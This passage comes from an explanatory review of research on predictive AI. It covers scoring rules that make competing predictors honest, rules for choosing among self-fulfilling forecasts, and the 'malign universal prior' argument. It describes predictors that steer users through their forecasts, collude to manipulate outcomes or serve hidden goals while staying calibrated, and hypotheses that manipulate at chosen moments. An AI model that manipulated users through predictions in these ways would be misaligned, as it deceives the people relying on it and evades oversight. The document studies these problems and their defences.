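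Users may be reluctant to believe the more favourable forecast and ignore the other. With two predictors, they can average the forecasts instead, provided their preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition. With three or more, averaging can fail because a single honest predictor may not be able to outweigh the rest. Hudson shows that a little randomness fixes this, for instance by having the user occasionally leave one predictor out of the average.

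Hudson also proves that any symmetric rule must have the form above if it strictly rewards honesty about the action taken and leads to the best action in every equilibrium, whatever the user prefers. The only possible difference is an added term that depends solely on the other predictors' reports. Such an incentive for honesty is therefore unlikely to arise by accident, and developers would have to build it in. The theorem doesn't rule out asymmetric arrangements. In one example from Oesterheld and Conitzer, an expert who knows the best action receives a share of the user's utility, and a second expert receives an ordinary accuracy score for predicting that action's result.

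### Forecasts for the actions not taken

Hudson's guarantee is weaker for the other actions. A predictor gains nothing by lying about them, but it also loses nothing if the lie is small. Large lies are risky, because a rival can make the user take that action and expose the lie. In the example, a rival could do this by giving the worse action slightly more than 50%. That forecast would also be wrong, so the rival benefits only if the first predictor was further off. Under the logarithmic rule, the first predictor can give the worse action anything between about 8% and 50% without the rival benefiting. If the worse action's real chance were 45%, the range would shrink to between 40% and 50%. Forecasts are therefore fairly reliable for options that were nearly good enough, but may show only that a bad option is bad.

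That may not be enough for a developer who wants to train an AI system on the predicted results of many actions but can carry out only one. Hudson shows that a user who randomises among several actions gets honest forecasts for all of them, under mild conditions on how the user chooses. Unlike in Chen and colleagues' scheme, the user can leave out any action that is too dangerous.

A more aggressive method is for the user to always take an action on which the predictors disagree, if there is one. In theory this makes the predictors honest about everything, but in practice even slight noise would create disagreements, and the user would choose actions more or less at random.

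### What happened in training

Hudson also tested the remedy in the simulation where a predictor learned to steer a simulated user's choice among eight actions. Each action had eight possible outcomes, and a randomly initialised neural network set their real probabilities from the action and eight variables describing the situation.

Hudson created the competition in two ways. In the "exact" version, the predictor competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. In the other, one model produced two slightly different forecasts using dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. In both versions, accuracy rose for the actions the user chose and across all eight, and the user's benefit kept growing.

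The training gradient, which ran through the user's choice, shows why. If a forecast makes an action more likely, the predictor's score changes by the increase in likelihood times the difference between the two predictors' accuracy on that action. When the forecasts are identical, that difference is zero, so the part of the gradient that rewards steering the user's choice vanishes. This also explains why, when Hudson started from a predictor that had already learned to manipulate, the exact version did about as well as cutting the gradient through the user's choice.

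The dropout version did better than either. Hudson's preprint suggested that the user may have tried a wider range of actions during training. The published paper instead suggests that the more accurate of the two forecasts gained from having its action chosen, which helped training get unstuck. If so, training benefited from a small incentive to steer the user's choice.

The results barely changed when Hudson used the quadratic rule, averaged the forecasts, added predictors or first trained the model on historical data. In the main experiments, the simulated user chose actions at random, with better-looking actions more likely, so every action had some chance of being taken. These experiments didn't test the harder case of a user who always takes the best-looking action. One of the checks came closer to that case by having the user never take actions of below-median value, and the results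 again changed little.

### Where the competition could fail

The proof's weakest point seems to be its assumption that all predictors know the real probabilities. Suppose the better action has a 50% chance and the worse one 45%, but predictor B honestly forecasts only 20% for the worse one. If A gives the worse action 51%, the user takes it. A's forecast is off by 6 points and B's by 25, so A expects to gain about 0.15, compared with nothing if it had been honest. When A knows more than B, it therefore has a reason to steer the user towards the actions B understands least.

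Random errors are a problem even if both predictors are honest, because a user who always believes the more favourable forecast will tend to pick actions that one predictor has overestimated.

Two copies of one model have the same knowledge, and the proof applies if each copy treats the other's answer as fixed. But if a copy expects the other to answer exactly as it does, it expects a score of zero whatever it answers, so the competition gives it no reason to be honest.

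Two predictors that care only about their scores can't both gain by colluding, because their scores always add up to zero. But if they also want the same outcome, they could agree to understate how well a particular action would turn out, which would keep their scores at zero and get them that outcome. Each could score higher by breaking the agreement, but would do so only if it cared more about its score than about the outcome. Competition removes a reward for manipulation, but not the goals a predictor already has.

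The result also concerns equilibria, which training might not reach. Universal honesty is always an equilibrium under Hudson's main rules, but the small simulation is the only evidence here that training reaches it.

The list of actions must also be complete and detailed. In Hudson's example, a diner asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant but not for each dish. A predictor could then influence what the diner orders, perhaps by predicting a disappointing meal so that the diner picks something cheap. Listing every dish would solve this, but the list would be very long. The user can instead split the options into two groups, ask what will happen if the choice comes from each group, and repeat the process with the better group until one option remains. That takes 10 comparisons for 1,024 options. Hudson proves that the predictors stay honest throughout, although early forecasts affect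 which questions come later.

*Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) points out that the list of outcomes also matters, because a user who lumps minor and major failures together may choose a different action from one who separates them, even if every forecast is honest. Listing every detail would make forecasts too long to read, so the paper uses joint scoring rules to look for the simplest set of outcomes where dividing them further wouldn't change the decision. This method has the familiar problem that a user who takes only one action can't tell what they missed about the others.

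Finally, the forecast may affect people other than the user. A newspaper's editor could privately ask how likely a bank run is after each possible headline and then choose a headline. But if depositors also read the forecasts, the forecasts can affect the bank through the depositors' reactions as well as through the editor's decision.

Competition still helps when only one forecast is public. Suppose one predictor announces the chance of a run, and a rival reads the announcement, then makes a forecast that stays secret until the outcome is known. If the first predictor announces 100%, the rival can win by answering 94.6%, as the newspaper's unread rival did earlier. The first predictor can avoid losing only by announcing a fixed point. It no longer gains by making the outcome more certain, but the scoring still gives it no reason to announce 10% rather than 90%.

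## Choosing among several self-fulfilling answers by a fixed rule

In the bank-run example, forecasts of 10% and 90% would both come true, so something other than honesty must determine which one the newspaper prints. That could be a tie-break in the code, the order in which a program tries answers, or a goal that nobody gave the predictor on purpose.

Heitzig argues that this choice is more worrying than the influence itself. When a question has only one fixed point, a predictor with a hidden goal can serve that goal only by reporting something false, and its errors will eventually show up in its record. But when there are two, it can serve the goal and stay accurate. If it announced a 90% chance of a bank run in each of a thousand towns, about 900 banks would suffer runs, and an auditor would find its forecasts perfectly calibrated. Twenty questions with two fixed points each allow about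 a million combinations of honest answers.

A prediction can do harm even when only one answer is self-fulfilling. The forum post *Predicting perverse donors* describes a donor who has written a cheque for £1,000,000 but first asks the recipient to predict the amount. The donor then replaces the cheque with one for a pound less than the prediction. The only accurate prediction is zero, which costs the recipient the full amount. An oracle that gave this answer would be benign, because it didn't select the answer for its effect, but the recipient would have been better off not asking it.

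### Rules that pick one number

One rule is to announce the self-fulfilling forecast with the highest expected score. As explained earlier, this favours extreme forecasts, and the designer's choice of scoring rule determines which extreme forecast is chosen.

Another rule is to accept whichever fixed point retraining reaches. Oesterheld and colleagues think this is probably safer, because the predictor doesn't choose the fixed point to serve a goal. But whoever sets the first forecast can still choose the fixed point, in the newspaper example by starting the forecast just below or just above 60%. The researchers also suggest using such a predictor only where there is a single, desirable fixed point, which requires someone to know the fixed points beforehand.

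People can also write a rule that states which answer they prefer. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for Scientist AI, a design that surrounds a predictor with audited code. The code queries the predictor for the probability that would result if a forecast q were released, and searches for a q that matches that probability. If several match, the code may choose the one with the lowest predicted harm. If none matches, it can use the closest one.

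For the newspaper, this rule would sensibly choose 10%. However, Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, object that choosing the "better" forecast raises the same problem as aligning an AI that acts. Bengio and colleagues partly agree, writing that a definition of harm able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve alignment by itself. Less is required of their criterion than of an agent's goal, since it only ranks a few honest answers and people can inspect it. Their proposal seems weaker in relying on the predictor for the harm estimates, because nobody ever finds out whether the predictor was right about the harm from an answer that the code rejected.

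### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig's rule lets the oracle report a set of probabilities, C, instead of a single number. The function f(C) gives the chance of the event after people read C. The empty set, ∅, stands for giving no answer, so f(∅) is the baseline.

It might seem enough to require that f(C) be one of the values in C. But if 10% and 90% are both self-fulfilling, each passes this test alone, and the two sets have no values in common, so there is no smallest set to report. The range from 0% to 100% also passes for every question. Heitzig therefore adds a stricter condition. Readers may adopt any part of an answer, for example by remembering only its lower end, so the set must contain the result of adopting each part and no other values:

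C = {f(C′) : C′ is any part of C, including ∅ and C itself}.

The traffic example with a sudden jump shows how to find such a set. No single forecast could be right in that example, because the chance of a jam was 90% for forecasts below 50% and 10% for all others. Suppose drivers respond to the midpoint of whatever they read, and the baseline is 90%.

1. Start with the empty answer. It leads to 90%, so add 90%.
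2. Drivers who read 90% stay away, which leads to 10%, so add 10%.
3. Drivers who read 10% bring the chance back to 90%. Those who read "10% or 90%" go by the midpoint, 50%, which leads to 10%. Neither result is new, so the search stops.

The oracle reports "10% or 90%", which remains correct whichever part the drivers adopt.

The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest set of this kind always exists. A set is "sealed" if it contains the results of adopting each of its parts, even if it also contains other values. The range from 0% to 100% is sealed. The overlap of any sealed sets is also sealed, because a part of the overlap is a part of each set. The overlap of all sealed sets is therefore the smallest sealed set. It can't contain any value that none of its parts produces, because deleting such values would leave a smaller sealed set. So it meets Heitzig's condition, and every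 other set that meets the condition contains it.

This theorem doesn't require the reaction to be continuous, unlike the one Grunberg and Modigliani used. Continuity matters only for the search, which may approach a value indefinitely without reaching it. If f is continuous, adding those limiting values completes the answer. Rounding answers outwards to a fixed number of decimals makes the search finish. If the forecast has no effect on the event, the set shrinks to a single number, the ordinary forecast.

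### The startup example

In Heitzig's main example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors also read the answer. Without an answer, the chance of success is 40%. Announcing 10%, 80% or 90% would make that forecast accurate. The 80% forecast is unstable, because repeatedly correcting a forecast slightly below it leads down to 10%, and repeatedly correcting one slightly above it leads up to 90%.

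People react to the midpoint m of the answer, but a wide answer unsettles them and pulls the chance back towards 40%. If w is the answer's width and g(m) is the chance after a single forecast of m, then

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) × g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4.

The search begins with the baseline of 40%. Reading 40% discourages people and lowers the chance to 31%. In the next round, reading 31% alone leads to 23%, and reading "31% or 40%" leads to 27%. Further rounds add values approaching 10%, but none above 40%. The smallest set contains everything from 10% to about 26%, plus isolated values up to 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90%, although either would come true if predicted.

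Heitzig also offers an "even-handed" variant, which starts the search from the baseline and all the self-fulfilling values together. In this example, it gives an unbroken range from 10% to 90%.

Ranges with gaps are awkward to report, so another version allows only unbroken ranges. Heitzig proves that the answer in this version runs from the baseline to the fixed point that someone would reach by starting at the baseline and repeatedly correcting the forecast. The proof assumes that g is continuous, that a higher forecast never lowers the chance, and that people react to a range as they would to some single forecast inside it. The fixed point reached this way is not always the one nearest the baseline. From a baseline of 60%, the founder's corrections would lead to 10%, although 90% is closer.

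The startup example breaks the third condition, but only for narrow ranges near 100%. The search never reaches those ranges, so the range version still gives 10% to 40%. The gaps in the smallest set seem to come from allowing answers with gaps. Heitzig attributes them to the broken condition, but an example in the paper's appendix has gaps even though the condition holds.

Heitzig's formulas also give the founder's chance after she and her investors read each answer:

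| Rule | Answer | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | None | 40% |
| Highest quadratic score among honest answers | 10% or 90% (a tie) | 10% or 90% |
| Retraining on many similar startups, from 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Written preference for fewer failed startups | 90% | 90% |
| Smallest unbroken range | 10% to 40% | 22% |
| Even-handed range | 10% to 90% | 41% |

Giving the smallest range nearly halves the founder's chance compared with giving no answer. Nobody chose that range to hurt her, and it is correct, since 22% lies inside it. The rule only stops the oracle from choosing among answers, so the answer it gives can still have a large and unwelcome influence.

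### How much the rule settles

The baseline alone determines which answer the smallest-set rule selects. Every answer includes the baseline because the empty set counts as a part of every set. If it didn't count, 10% alone and 90% alone would both meet the condition again. A small difference in the baseline can therefore change the answer completely. In the newspaper example, assuming that depositors meet the third condition, a baseline of 59% gives a range from 10% to 59%, while a baseline of 61% gives a range from 61% to 90%.

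The same sensitivity appears in the donor example. *Predicting perverse donors* points out that the accurate prediction is unrelated to the amount on the original cheque. If the donor gave a pound more than the prediction instead of a pound less, the only accurate prediction would change from zero to the donor's maximum of £2,000,000. Heitzig's range would change from £0–£1,000,000 to £1,000,000–£2,000,000. Both ranges include the original £1,000,000, so the recipient can see how far a prediction might move the gift.

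It is also unclear what "no answer" means once people rely on an oracle. If a trusted oracle declined to say whether a bank was about to fail, depositors might take its silence as a warning. The baseline would then describe how they react to a refusal, which could be quite different from how they would have acted if nobody had asked.

The even-handed variant depends less on the baseline, but its answers can be too wide to use. A founder who hears "10% to 90%" learns little, and her chance barely moves from 40%. The variant must also include every self-fulfilling answer, however strange. In another example from *Predicting perverse donors*, the owner of a company with a yearly profit of a hundred thousand dollars hears a forecast of ten million. The owner cancels every project except one huge gamble, which succeeds because of the new funding. A stranger forecast, £192,116,518,914.20, spells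 "SUPERINT" when its digits are converted to letters. The owner takes this as advice to build a superintelligence, which then produces exactly that profit. An even-handed range would have to extend at least that far, and its upper end might be the message itself. The smallest-set rule could leave such answers out, as long as the search from the baseline never led to them.

Heitzig leaves open which version should be the standard. For the founder, the choice between the two ranges in the table makes a difference of 19 percentage points, so whoever fixes the rule still has real power. But they choose once for all questions, so they have much less room to favour a particular outcome than an oracle that chose afresh each time. An auditor can also check that the oracle followed the rule.

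Heitzig's condition also covers only cases where everyone adopts the same part of the answer. If the founder believes 40% and her investors believe 10%, the result may fall outside the range.

The most serious difficulty is that the oracle has to predict how people would react to answers it never gives. Even with ranges that start and end on whole percentages, there are 5,151 possible answers, and each real question tests only one. Heitzig proposes having a neural network estimate the reactions and a separate search find the answer. Developers could then grade the network on accuracy alone, provided no gradient passes back through the search. But they could use outcomes to correct the network only on the answers people actually read. If the network misjudged the newspaper's baseline by two points, or had a hidden reason to distort that estimate, the error would change the forecast that the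 search produces.

Random erasure, the method behind the counterfactual oracle, could supply some of the missing data, because each time an answer is withheld, we can observe what happens without one. Where Heitzig's three conditions hold, the oracle needs data only on reactions to the baseline and to each successive correction, rather than to thousands of ranges. Testing those reactions directly would still require announcing forecasts that are wrong by the oracle's own estimate.

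## Hostile hypotheses inside a universal predictor

Heitzig's rule stops an oracle from choosing among its answers, but it still depends on the oracle's estimates of how people would react. An inductor makes its estimates by weighing many hypotheses. If some describe agents who would gain from a particular prediction, they could distort the estimates however good the scoring rule is. In a 2016 blog post, Christiano argued that this would happen in the most general inductor anyone has defined.

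### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting a sequence of bits by considering every computer program that could have printed it. Each program gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. With ℓ(p) for the length of a program p, a string x has the total weight

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

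This weighting is the universal prior. Solomonoff induction uses it to predict the next bit, and the probability that this bit is a 1 is

M(x followed by 1) / M(x).

Programs that have printed a wrong bit drop out, and the others keep their weights relative to one another. (The probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1, as Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction*, because some programs stop printing.)

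Suppose the data so far are 01010101. Program A, which is 10 bits long, prints 01 forever. Program B, which is 15 bits long, prints 01 four times and then only 1s. Both programs match the data, so their weights depend only on their lengths. A's weight is 1/1,024 and B's is 1/32,768, a ratio of 32 to 1. If these were the only two programs, the inductor would give a 97% chance that the next bit is 0. If B were three bits shorter than A, the inductor would instead give an 89% chance that the next bit is 1.

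*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses a version in which the hypotheses are probability distributions, each weighted by the length of the shortest program that identifies it. It also gives the theorem that made Solomonoff induction famous: if the data come from any distribution that a computer could calculate, the inductor's predictions become accurate as the data accumulate. The theorem doesn't specify when the remaining errors occur. It also doesn't cover a world that reacts to the inductor's own predictions, because what happens in such a world may not be computable.

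### From short programs to hostile predictions

Christiano's argument begins with the fact that a short program can generate a whole universe. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) illustrates this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to a few simple rules. Programmers who compete to write short code have written these rules in as little as 6 bytes. Xu guesses that another 8 bytes could describe a starting pattern that eventually produces intelligent life, though nobody knows whether such a small pattern would be enough. Instructions for which cell to read and how often bring the total to about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, within a plausible range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

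Given enough time, the inhabitants might work out their own physics and realise that a short program describes it. They would then know that their behaviour affects the universal prior. In Xu's example, a program simulates our universe from the beginning and, starting in the year 2100, prints 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. We could control its output by moving iron. But the program is long, so it has very little weight in the prior. A civilisation that wanted influence would instead look for places in its universe where much shorter programs read their output.

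A civilisation might have a motive to control the universal prior's predictions if people in another universe base important decisions on them, because it could then influence those decisions. It might, for instance, persuade those people to run a program that recreates the civilisation.

To do so, they would first need a perfect record of predictions. They could simulate other universes, look for people who are about to make an important decision with the prior, and copy the sensor data those people have collected. They would then write out this data at the place the program reads, followed by whatever continuation leads to the decision they want. Until that continuation begins, the inductor would have no evidence against the program. Such a program is a malign hypothesis, one that predicts well until a moment chosen to influence whoever uses the prediction.

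A program that switches from accurate to manipulative predictions doesn't have to be longer than one that never switches, although B was longer than A. Xu points out that the program only has to contain a universe whose inhabitants then decide when to switch, so nobody has to write the switch into the program.

### The comparison in bits

A malign hypothesis matters only if its weight is comparable to the true hypothesis's. Suppose an inductor has to predict what a person will type next. Xu compares programs that simulate the person's surroundings, the whole Earth, or the whole universe from its beginning. The universe program may be the shortest, because the universe probably started out much simpler than Earth is now, and running time doesn't count. But the program must also pick out one keyboard from everything in the universe, which could take many bits.

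Another program could simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. Xu uses a made-up programming language to show how this indirect program might be shorter than one that simulates our universe directly. In this language, programmers must type every letter of code ten times, except for text in quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any long program is to put ordinary code in quotation marks and add a single command to run it.

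The inhabitants of the other universe also have an advantage in finding the right data, because they care only about data that someone gives to an inductor before an important decision. They can ignore nearly everything else in our universe. Participants in the debate call this narrowing the "anthropic update". In the table, the direct program simulates our universe and reads the sensor. The 128 bits come from Xu, the 7 bits are explained below, and the other figures are invented.

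| What the program has to settle | Direct program | Malign program |
|---|---|---|
| The inhabitants' universe and where to read it | None | 128 bits |
| The inhabitants' decision to try | None | 7 bits |
| Our universe | 400 bits | 400 bits |
| Which data in our universe | 200 bits | 40 bits |
| Total | 600 bits | 575 bits |

The malign program is 25 bits shorter, so it has about 34 million times the weight. In the exchange *response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano explains why the decision to try could add so few bits. If the inhabitants try with a probability of only 1%, the weight falls by a factor of 100, or about 7 bits.

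The result depends almost entirely on the last row before the total. Xu suggests that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that favours the inhabitants, which would save them 20 to 30 bits. Perhaps one decision in a thousand is important, which would save another 10. Together, these savings would be less than the 128 bits needed to specify the universe. The argument therefore works only if the direct program needs far more bits to find the sensor than the inhabitants need to find an important decision. Xu thinks the relevant information adds up to a million bytes or more, but nobody has calculated it.

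Frequent use could also remove the advantage. Charlie Steiner set out to show that the prior is mostly harmless but ended up convinced that it is malign, in a 2022 post listed in LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*. Steiner's reasoning applies mainly when the prior is used for the first time or in a very unusual way. If everyone in our universe used such an inductor, knowing that someone had used one would no longer help to locate the data. The 40 bits in the table would rise to 200, and the direct program would have a 135-bit advantage.

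Two publications from 2026 raise doubts about any count of this kind. A program's length depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the choice of universal machine, a computer that can run every program. Advocates of Solomonoff induction reply that changing the language changes all lengths by at most a constant. Sterkenburg answers that this constant can be arbitrarily large, so the probabilities of a given sequence under two languages can differ by any factor. A language with a built-in command for our laws of physics could easily overturn a lead of 25 bits.

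*The Wrong Razor* (2026) shows that on any finite list of hypotheses, every prior that gives each hypothesis a nonzero probability is within a factor of two of a simplicity prior in some language. This is because a hypothesis with a 30% probability can have a 2-bit name, which gives it a weight of 25%, and the same rounding works for all the others. So the claim that simple hypotheses weigh more means very little until the language is fixed.

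This makes it hard to claim that the universal prior is malign in general. It is less reassuring for someone who has already chosen a language without knowing which universes have short descriptions in it, and Xu expects the inhabitants of those universes to look for the users whose language favours them. One possible defence Xu mentions is to pick the language at random, using detailed historical records that would take a lot of computation to simulate.

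### Whether the inhabitants could do it

The AI researcher Michael Cohen, Christiano's opponent in the same exchange, objects that the inhabitants can't know which part of their universe the program reads, because nothing that happens inside a simulation reveals how the program turns events there into output. Cohen imagines inhabitants who know everything about their program except 80 output instructions, each of which could be "write 0", "write 1" or "do nothing". That leaves 3⁸⁰ possibilities, about 10³⁸, and intelligence wouldn't help them guess the right one. Cohen also doubts that sensible agents would toss coins to decide whether to devote themselves to a project so unlikely to succeed.

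Christiano replies that the inhabitants don't need to guess correctly, because they can write their message in many places at once, such as in star-sized clumps of matter, in the highest-energy events in their universe, or with a quadrillion cameras. Most reading rules would miss all of these, but most would also miss an ordinary camera on Earth, which nobody built to be easy for a program to find. Cohen's objection implies a limit on how well the inhabitants can choose where to write, but it doesn't seem to show that they would do worse than the camera, which is the only comparison that matters. Christiano concedes that the camera has the advantage of existing earlier in history, when there are fewer other things a program could read.

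Timing causes a similar problem. If a program reads a cell in the Game of Life from the first step, it will print a lot before any intelligent life exists. Xu answers that the direct program also has to start reading late, when the sensor switches on, and that some very large numbers have short descriptions.

Civilisations with different goals might also cancel each other out, though Xu thinks that one very simple universe might outweigh the rest. Xu also suggests that a hundred equally powerful civilisations might each try to influence the predictor with a probability of 1%, which would give each a hundredth of the influence on average. This second possibility requires a lot of cooperation between civilisations that can never communicate.

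A 2024 post by the blogger nostalgebraist, on the same LessWrong list, raises a more basic difficulty. The inhabitants of a computable universe can influence the universal prior, but they can't simulate anyone using it, because no computer can calculate it. They could simulate people who use a practical substitute, but such a substitute would favour fast programs, and a program that simulates an entire universe before it prints anything is extremely slow. The inhabitants therefore can't influence any predictor whose users they can study.

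Part of this objection can be answered. To manipulate the first person who consults the prior, the inhabitants only have to simulate events up to that consultation and copy the data. They could then simulate what the person would do after each possible answer, without working out which answer the prior would give. Steering a process also doesn't always require the ability to reproduce it. For example, one of ten experts advising a government may be able to win its trust without simulating the other nine. But these replies don't address the point about practical predictors.

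*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) lists the conditions that the hostile universe, which it calls Adversaria, would have to meet. Adversaria must be simple, and it must evolve intelligent life without having intelligence written into its program, because the direct program could use a ready-made description of intelligence to find us in fewer bits. Life probably has to appear fairly early, since pointing to a very late moment can take many bits. The inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other universes, have plenty of spare computing power, and perhaps reach agreements with rivals whose behaviour they can't calculate. Our own universe must be computable and preferably simple as well. Wyeth sees no obvious logical flaw in the argument but thinks that even if all these conditions are met, Adversaria has no overwhelming advantage at the start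 and loses weight as time passes.

### Taylor's attempted repairs

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* starts from the anthropic update. The inhabitants of the other universe can use the fact that someone will give the data to an inductor, but Solomonoff induction can't. Taylor suggests that a "naturalised" inductor, which treats itself as part of the world it predicts, might solve this. The direct program in the table would then also need only about 40 bits to find its data, for a total of 440, which is 135 fewer than the malign program. A reply under the post proposes doing this by letting hypotheses refer to the inductor's own code in very few bits, so that "the place where this code is running" becomes a short description.

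Such an inductor is open to a different attack, which Taylor calls simulation warfare. Aliens in our own universe could guess what data people will give their inductor. They could then build many copies of it and give each one that data, followed by a manipulative message. If there are a thousand copies and one original, an inductor that assigns equal probability to being each of them will assign a 99.9% probability to the message coming next. The people who built the original would then read the message as its prediction.

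Taylor argues that if the designers tried to exclude simulations, the aliens could use real planets instead, leaving no simulation for the inductor to detect. With many galaxies available, they could set up "zoos" that look like planets where life evolved naturally, and use nanobots to influence what the person in the sealed room writes.

Dai later quantified a version of this argument in a comment that Wyeth quotes. Suppose the aliens live under the same laws of physics as we do and run a trillion full-scale reconstructions of our planet. Locating one reconstruction takes about as many bits as locating the original, so each has about the same weight, and together the reconstructions have about a trillion times as much weight as the original. Wyeth objects that each hypothesis must also specify when the aliens intervene. Few moments have short descriptions (fewer than 1,024 can be described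 in under 10 bits), so if nothing strange keeps happening, the inductor should eventually rule out being on a planet where aliens intervene. That could take many years, and the danger is greatest at the important moments before then.

Taylor's next idea is to weight each inductor by how much of the universe its users will influence. An original Earth might go on to settle a galaxy, while the aliens would probably give a zoo very little. If the original counts a million times as much as each zoo, a thousand zoos have only about 0.1% of the total weight. But someone has to write the measure of importance beforehand, and the aliens can exploit any mistake in it. If it overrates a certain region of space, they can give that region to their zoos and lose little by it. To write a good measure, people would have to know which parts of the universe are valuable, and they would normally need a reliable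 inductor to find that out. Taylor and Christiano were both pessimistic about this.

A commenter on Taylor's post argues that nobody needs to write such a measure by hand, because an agent with the right goals would automatically care most about the cases where it has the most influence. But the commenter admits that this only moves the problem. If the agent learns its goals by predicting a human teacher, the aliens can distort those predictions instead.

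### A mistake or a correct inference

If most beings in our position live in simulations or zoos, the inductor's conclusion that we do too may be right. Wyeth used to think this settled the matter, since people who trust the prior should then also take the simulators seriously, and nobody has been attacked. Some philosophers would agree with such an inductor. Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, argues that our world is far more likely to be a simulation than the basic reality in which any simulations run.

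Wyeth changed position because Solomonoff induction has no built-in assumption that its data come from something that makes predictions. Under its prior, the data might as well come from the inside of a star or a random cloud of dust, so it takes many bits to specify that they come from a robot's sensor. Adversaria explains why they do, because its inhabitants are interested only in decision-makers. But people already know that anything that makes predictions about their universe is part of it, so they have nothing to explain. Wyeth compares the inductor to someone who is amazed to be a thinking being instead of a rock and concludes that a thinking creator must have wanted it that way.

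On this view, the anthropic advantage is an error that a naturalised inductor would correct. Simulation warfare is harder to dismiss, because in that case the copies exist and the inductor may count them correctly.

Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, locates the mistake in the question people ask, using an example that doesn't involve a universal prior. Humanity must decide whether to fight a neighbouring alien civilisation or accept its demands, and it asks a superintelligent oracle how likely the president is to approve of each decision ten years later. By any ordinary calculation, humanity would win the war and the president would be satisfied. But the oracle infers that it is probably in a simulation, because someone could easily run millions of short simulations of an oracle facing this question. It also estimates that the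 simulators' values are closer to the aliens' than to humanity's, so they would show it a satisfied president if humanity gave in and a dissatisfied one if humanity fought. The oracle therefore reports that the president is more likely to approve of giving in, and humanity gives in.

Matolcsi identifies two problems. First, the simulations that take the least computation contain only the oracle and what it observes, so it may be reasonable for the oracle to predict that it is in a simulation. A farmer on the border has much less reason to expect to be in one. Second, people asked for a probability when they needed to know which decision was better overall. Suppose there is one real crisis and 999 simulated ones, and the right decision is worth a million times as much in the real one. The chance that this is the real crisis is only 0.1%, but the real crisis accounts for 99.9% of what is at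 stake. People should therefore act as if the crisis were real, even if they accept the oracle's probabilities.

When the universe is infinite and every kind of event happens infinitely often, the universal prior provides a way of counting. The simulators then need a short description instead of many copies. Matolcsi's remedy closely resembles Taylor's weighting by importance, and both require somebody to decide how much each world matters. Matolcsi's has the advantage that people can apply it themselves when they make decisions, so the oracle doesn't need a correct measure of importance before it can predict anything.

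Refusing to be influenced might also help. One commenter on Wyeth's post suggests that simulators would only target an agent that gives in, so a firm policy of ignoring them would remove their motive. Another replies that a malign hypothesis looks to the agent like any other belief about the world. The agent has to act on its beliefs, and it has no separate way to find out which of them to distrust. This seems right about an inductor on its own, but its users can decide not to rely on it. Xu notes that if everyone refused to base decisions on the universal prior, nobody would gain anything by manipulating it.

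### Predictors that people can build

The universal prior is uncomputable because no computer can run a predictor that learns every computable sequence, a limit that the philosopher Hilary Putnam identified in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, a program can generate a sequence that the predictor never learns. At each step, the program calculates the predictor's forecast and chooses a next bit to which the predictor gave a probability of 50% or less.

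Steiner thinks this makes the malign prior mostly a curiosity. Nobody makes decisions with Solomonoff induction, and a neural network of fixed size can't contain a simulation of another universe. Steiner regards inner optimisers in trained networks as a different problem, since they would arise because searching for solutions is useful, not because some universe's laws are short.

We can't infer that practical predictors inherit the faults of Solomonoff induction just because people sometimes describe them as approximations of it. Sterkenburg shows that any predictor that runs on a computer fits this description, given a suitable choice of language and limit on running time. No such predictor can learn all computable patterns, which is the one property that set Solomonoff induction apart. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, adds that computable approximations don't always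 converge on the same predictions, so a designer can't count on more data to correct a bad choice of language. A proof that the universal prior is malign, or that it is benign, would therefore be little evidence about any particular neural network.

But a predictor may not have to simulate a universe to take its inhabitants into account. Taylor points out that a hypothesis can use general reasoning to estimate how likely Earth is to be a zoo, and that such a hypothesis can be both short and fast. Matolcsi's oracle also relies on general reasoning. A reviewer of Xu's post thinks the attack needs only three things: a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the predictor's own observations, and enough intelligence to work out which kinds of civilisation are common. A capable AI system could have all three without resembling Solomonoff induction in any other way.

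Steiner doubts that general reasoning would reveal much about what the simulators want, because even someone who knew they existed would find this extremely hard to work out without running their universe. If a predictor can't tell whether its simulators would prefer war or surrender, it has no reason to favour either answer on their account. Matolcsi's oracle had to make a confident guess about the values of civilisations it had never observed. It is unclear whether a superintelligent system could do that. Matolcsi and Wyeth both expect the argument to make little difference in practice, at least for now.

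## Conditions that keep an inductor's outputs safe

If some of an inductor's hypotheses may be malign and nobody can tell which, its designers need guarantees that hold even with malign hypotheses present. Researchers have proved several, each under different assumptions. The oldest assumes only that one of the hypotheses is true or nearly true.

### A limit on total error

Suppose the true hypothesis has a weight of w before any data arrive. An inductor that averages its hypotheses gives the data at least w times the probability that the true hypothesis gives them, because the true hypothesis is one of the terms in the average. From this, Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, derives a bound on the inductor's squared errors. Added up over all time, their expected total is at most

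ln(1/w).

If none of the hypotheses is true but one stays within a total distance c of the truth, the bound uses that hypothesis's weight and rises by only c.

In the previous section's example, the true program was 600 bits long, so w is 2⁻⁶⁰⁰ and the bound is about 416. Over a billion predictions, the average squared error would be less than one two-millionth.

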